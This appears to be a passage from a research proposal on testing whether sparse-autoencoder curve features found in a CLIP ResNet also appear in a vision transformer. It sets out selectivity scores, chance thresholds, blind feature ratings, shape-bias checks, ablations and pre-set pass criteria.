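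None of these results is about a ViT. Cammarata's vision evidence comes from InceptionV1, a CNN, and the AlexNet study supports the opposite conclusion. But a ViT has the same kind of MLP layers as a language model, so the baseline a sparse autoencoder should outperform is the ViT's 3,072 hidden units per layer. The dimensions of the residual stream are a much weaker baseline, because a network could rotate the whole stream without changing what it computes.

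Researchers should train SAEs on both the residual stream and the MLP's hidden units, because superposition may differ between them. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that also holds for ViTs, the residual-stream SAE should find features that the stream's single dimensions don't show, while the MLP SAE should offer little improvement over the hidden units themselves.

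### Testing the curve family

Each test image would show one curve. Combining 36 orientations, 8 radii and 256 positions relative to the patch grid gives 36 × 8 × 256 = 73,728 images. For each feature, $r(\theta)$ is the average response to curves at orientation $\theta$, minus the feature's lowest average response. Averaging prevents a single curve from determining the value for an orientation, which could happen in the ViT test in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*.

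The selectivity score adapts the one that Mohan and colleagues used:

$$S_m = \frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\, e^{im\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}$$

With $m$ = 1, each response becomes an arrow that points toward its orientation. $S_1$ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Mohan and colleagues used $m$ = 2 because striped patterns, unlike curves, look the same after half a turn. A feature that responds equally to curves at 60° and 240° has an $S_1$ of 0 and an $S_2$ of 1, so calculating both scores identifies double-curve features like the one Gorton found.

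A complete family of orientation features can appear by chance. Mohan and colleagues count a unit as selective if it scores higher than 95% of versions with shuffled orientations. About 5% of units with no real preference would pass this test. In a dictionary of 12,288 features with no real preference, that would be about 614 features, or 17 for each of the 36 orientations. The test is also too lenient because any response that changes smoothly with orientation beats its shuffled versions, even in an untrained network.

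A stricter cutoff would be the $S_1$ score that only 0.1% of features exceed in SAEs trained on the random network. About 12 of 12,288 features would then pass by chance, enough to cover at most a third of the 36 orientations. A family counts as complete if each orientation has a feature that passes the cutoff and prefers that orientation.

The gaps between neurons need an equally clear definition. Gorton saw orientations in InceptionV1 that had no corresponding neuron, while Fel and colleagues describe the same network's neurons as together covering all orientations. Both descriptions can be right, because a neuron that prefers 40° still responds somewhat at 60°. Defining a gap as an orientation that no neuron *prefers*, with the same $S_1$ cutoff as for features, removes the disagreement. Larger dictionaries will fill more gaps simply because they have more features, so researchers should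 also repeat the comparison with random subsets of features that match the number of neurons (1,024 for the ResNet and 3,072 for the ViT).

Comparing activations across the 256 positions shows whether a ViT's curve features depend on the patch grid. A curve 12 pixels across fits inside a single patch at 25 of these positions (5 × 5), and a curve 24 pixels across fits at none. For each orientation, the researchers would add up the activations of all matching curve features near the curve, then divide the lowest total over the 256 positions by the highest. A ratio near 1 means that moving the curve makes little difference to the total, even if different features activate at the border between patches. The ResNet's third stage also has a 16-pixel stride, but it builds on earlier layers with smaller strides, so its ratio should be higher than that of the ViT's first layers. If the ViT's ratio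 starts low and rises with depth, that would suggest that attention combines the parts of a curve that are split between patches.

### Blind ratings of ordinary features

Curves are a small part of what a layer represents, so the study also needs a random sample of features. Raters would see photographs from ten levels of a feature's activation, as in Gorton's study, without knowing whether the feature came from an SAE, a neuron, a principal component, a partly random SAE or a random network. One person would describe the feature, and another would use the description to predict which of two new photographs activates it more.

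With 200 features from each source and a success rate of about 70%, differences of up to 9 percentage points could arise by chance. With smaller samples, such as the 100 features per layer that Han and colleagues inspected, only large differences would be detectable.

### Does the reconstruction still see the same shapes?

A reconstruction that keeps ImageNet accuracy could still change what the network relies on. If the SAE discards weak activations that carry texture, as the Top-K experiments suggest it might, a researcher could wrongly conclude that a ViT represents mostly shape.

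The researchers would replace the activations at all 196 positions with the autoencoder's reconstructions and run the rest of the network. In the ViT, they would leave the CLS token unchanged. As a control, they would replace every patch token with the average patch token and measure how much accuracy remains when only the CLS token is intact. CLIP can classify photographs by comparing them with captions, so neither network needs a new classifier.

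The researchers would then run the cue-conflict test twice on each network, once with the original activations and once with the reconstructed ones. The shape-bias ratio can rise just because texture information is lost, so they should report separately how often each network's predictions match the shape and how often they match the texture, along with both sensitivities from REFINED-BIAS.

If the scores change, the cause might be any error in the activations, not necessarily sparsity. Comparing the SAE with a PCA reconstruction that has the same error can test this. If the SAE changes the balance between shape and texture but PCA doesn't, the cause is probably the way the SAE chooses features.

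The anagram pairs test whether the reconstruction preserves the arrangement of parts. With the original 72 pairs, a different result on one pair moves the score by 1.4 points, so the larger set of 1,440 is better. The CLIP ResNet's score with its original activations would be interesting in itself, because Doshi and colleagues tested no CNN trained with captions. If that score is very low, though, the test can't show whether the SAE removed anything.

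### Does the curve family do the same job?

To compare what curve features do in each network, researchers would subtract the whole family's contribution at once, since neighboring features could make up for the loss of a single one.

The first test is a simple task in which both networks tell circles from polygons by matching images to captions. The test only works if both networks can do this before any features are removed. Removing curve features should make circles harder to recognize, and removing a group of line features with similar total activation should do the same for polygons. If both removals impair recognition of both shapes equally, the effect isn't specific to curves.

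Ordinary photographs allow a broader comparison. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers record how much the score for the correct caption falls when they remove the curve family. They then correlate the ResNet's 1,000 values with the ViT's. Because both networks may be more fragile on the same difficult categories, the correlation could be positive even if the curve families do different jobs. The researchers therefore also correlate the ResNet's curve family with other groups of ViT features that have the same size and similar activation. If the ViT's curve family gives a higher correlation than 95% of these groups, the two curve families probably do a similar job.

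### What would count as transfer

Researchers have to set the pass marks before training any SAEs, because with this many measurements something will look successful. Reasonable ones would be:

- a loss of no more than one percentage point of ImageNet accuracy with the reconstruction
- a lead of at least 10 points over every baseline in the blind ratings
- a complete curve family in at least four of five seeds, filling at least one gap between neurons
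- a change of no more than two points in how often the network names the shape or the texture

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The SAE passes in both networks, both have complete curve families, and removing the families has similar effects | Transfer |
| Both families are complete, but removing them has different effects | Partial: the same features do different jobs |
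| The ViT's family is complete only for curves that fit inside a patch | Partial: only short curves carry over |
| The SAE passes the other tests on the ViT, but its curve family has gaps | Partial: the method works, but the prediction about curves fails |
| The SAE beats the baselines on the ResNet but not on the ViT | Failure |
| The SAE doesn't beat the baselines on the ResNet either | No verdict, because there is no CNN result to transfer |

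A gap in the ViT's curve family could mean that the ViT doesn't represent that orientation or that the SAE missed it. A linear probe on the original activations can help distinguish the two. If the probe detects 60° curves but the SAE has no feature for them, the SAE missed information that is there. This will probably be the more common case, since Mohan and colleagues could still read orientation linearly from ViT layers after its geometry had changed. If the probe fails on the ViT but the same probe succeeds on the ResNet, that would be good evidence of a real difference between the two networks.

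If the ViT's shape scores change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its original activations, the verdict could still be positive, because the curve features could still be real. But researchers couldn't use that SAE to judge how much the ViT relies on shape compared with texture.

Even if every test passed, the result would apply only to one ResNet and one ViT. If the CLIP ConvNeXt and its matching ViT gave the same result, it would be reasonable to expect similar curve features in other CLIP networks. Expecting them in supervised or DINO networks would require testing another matched pair for each type of training, because the depth at which ViTs represent orientation varies so much with how they are trained.
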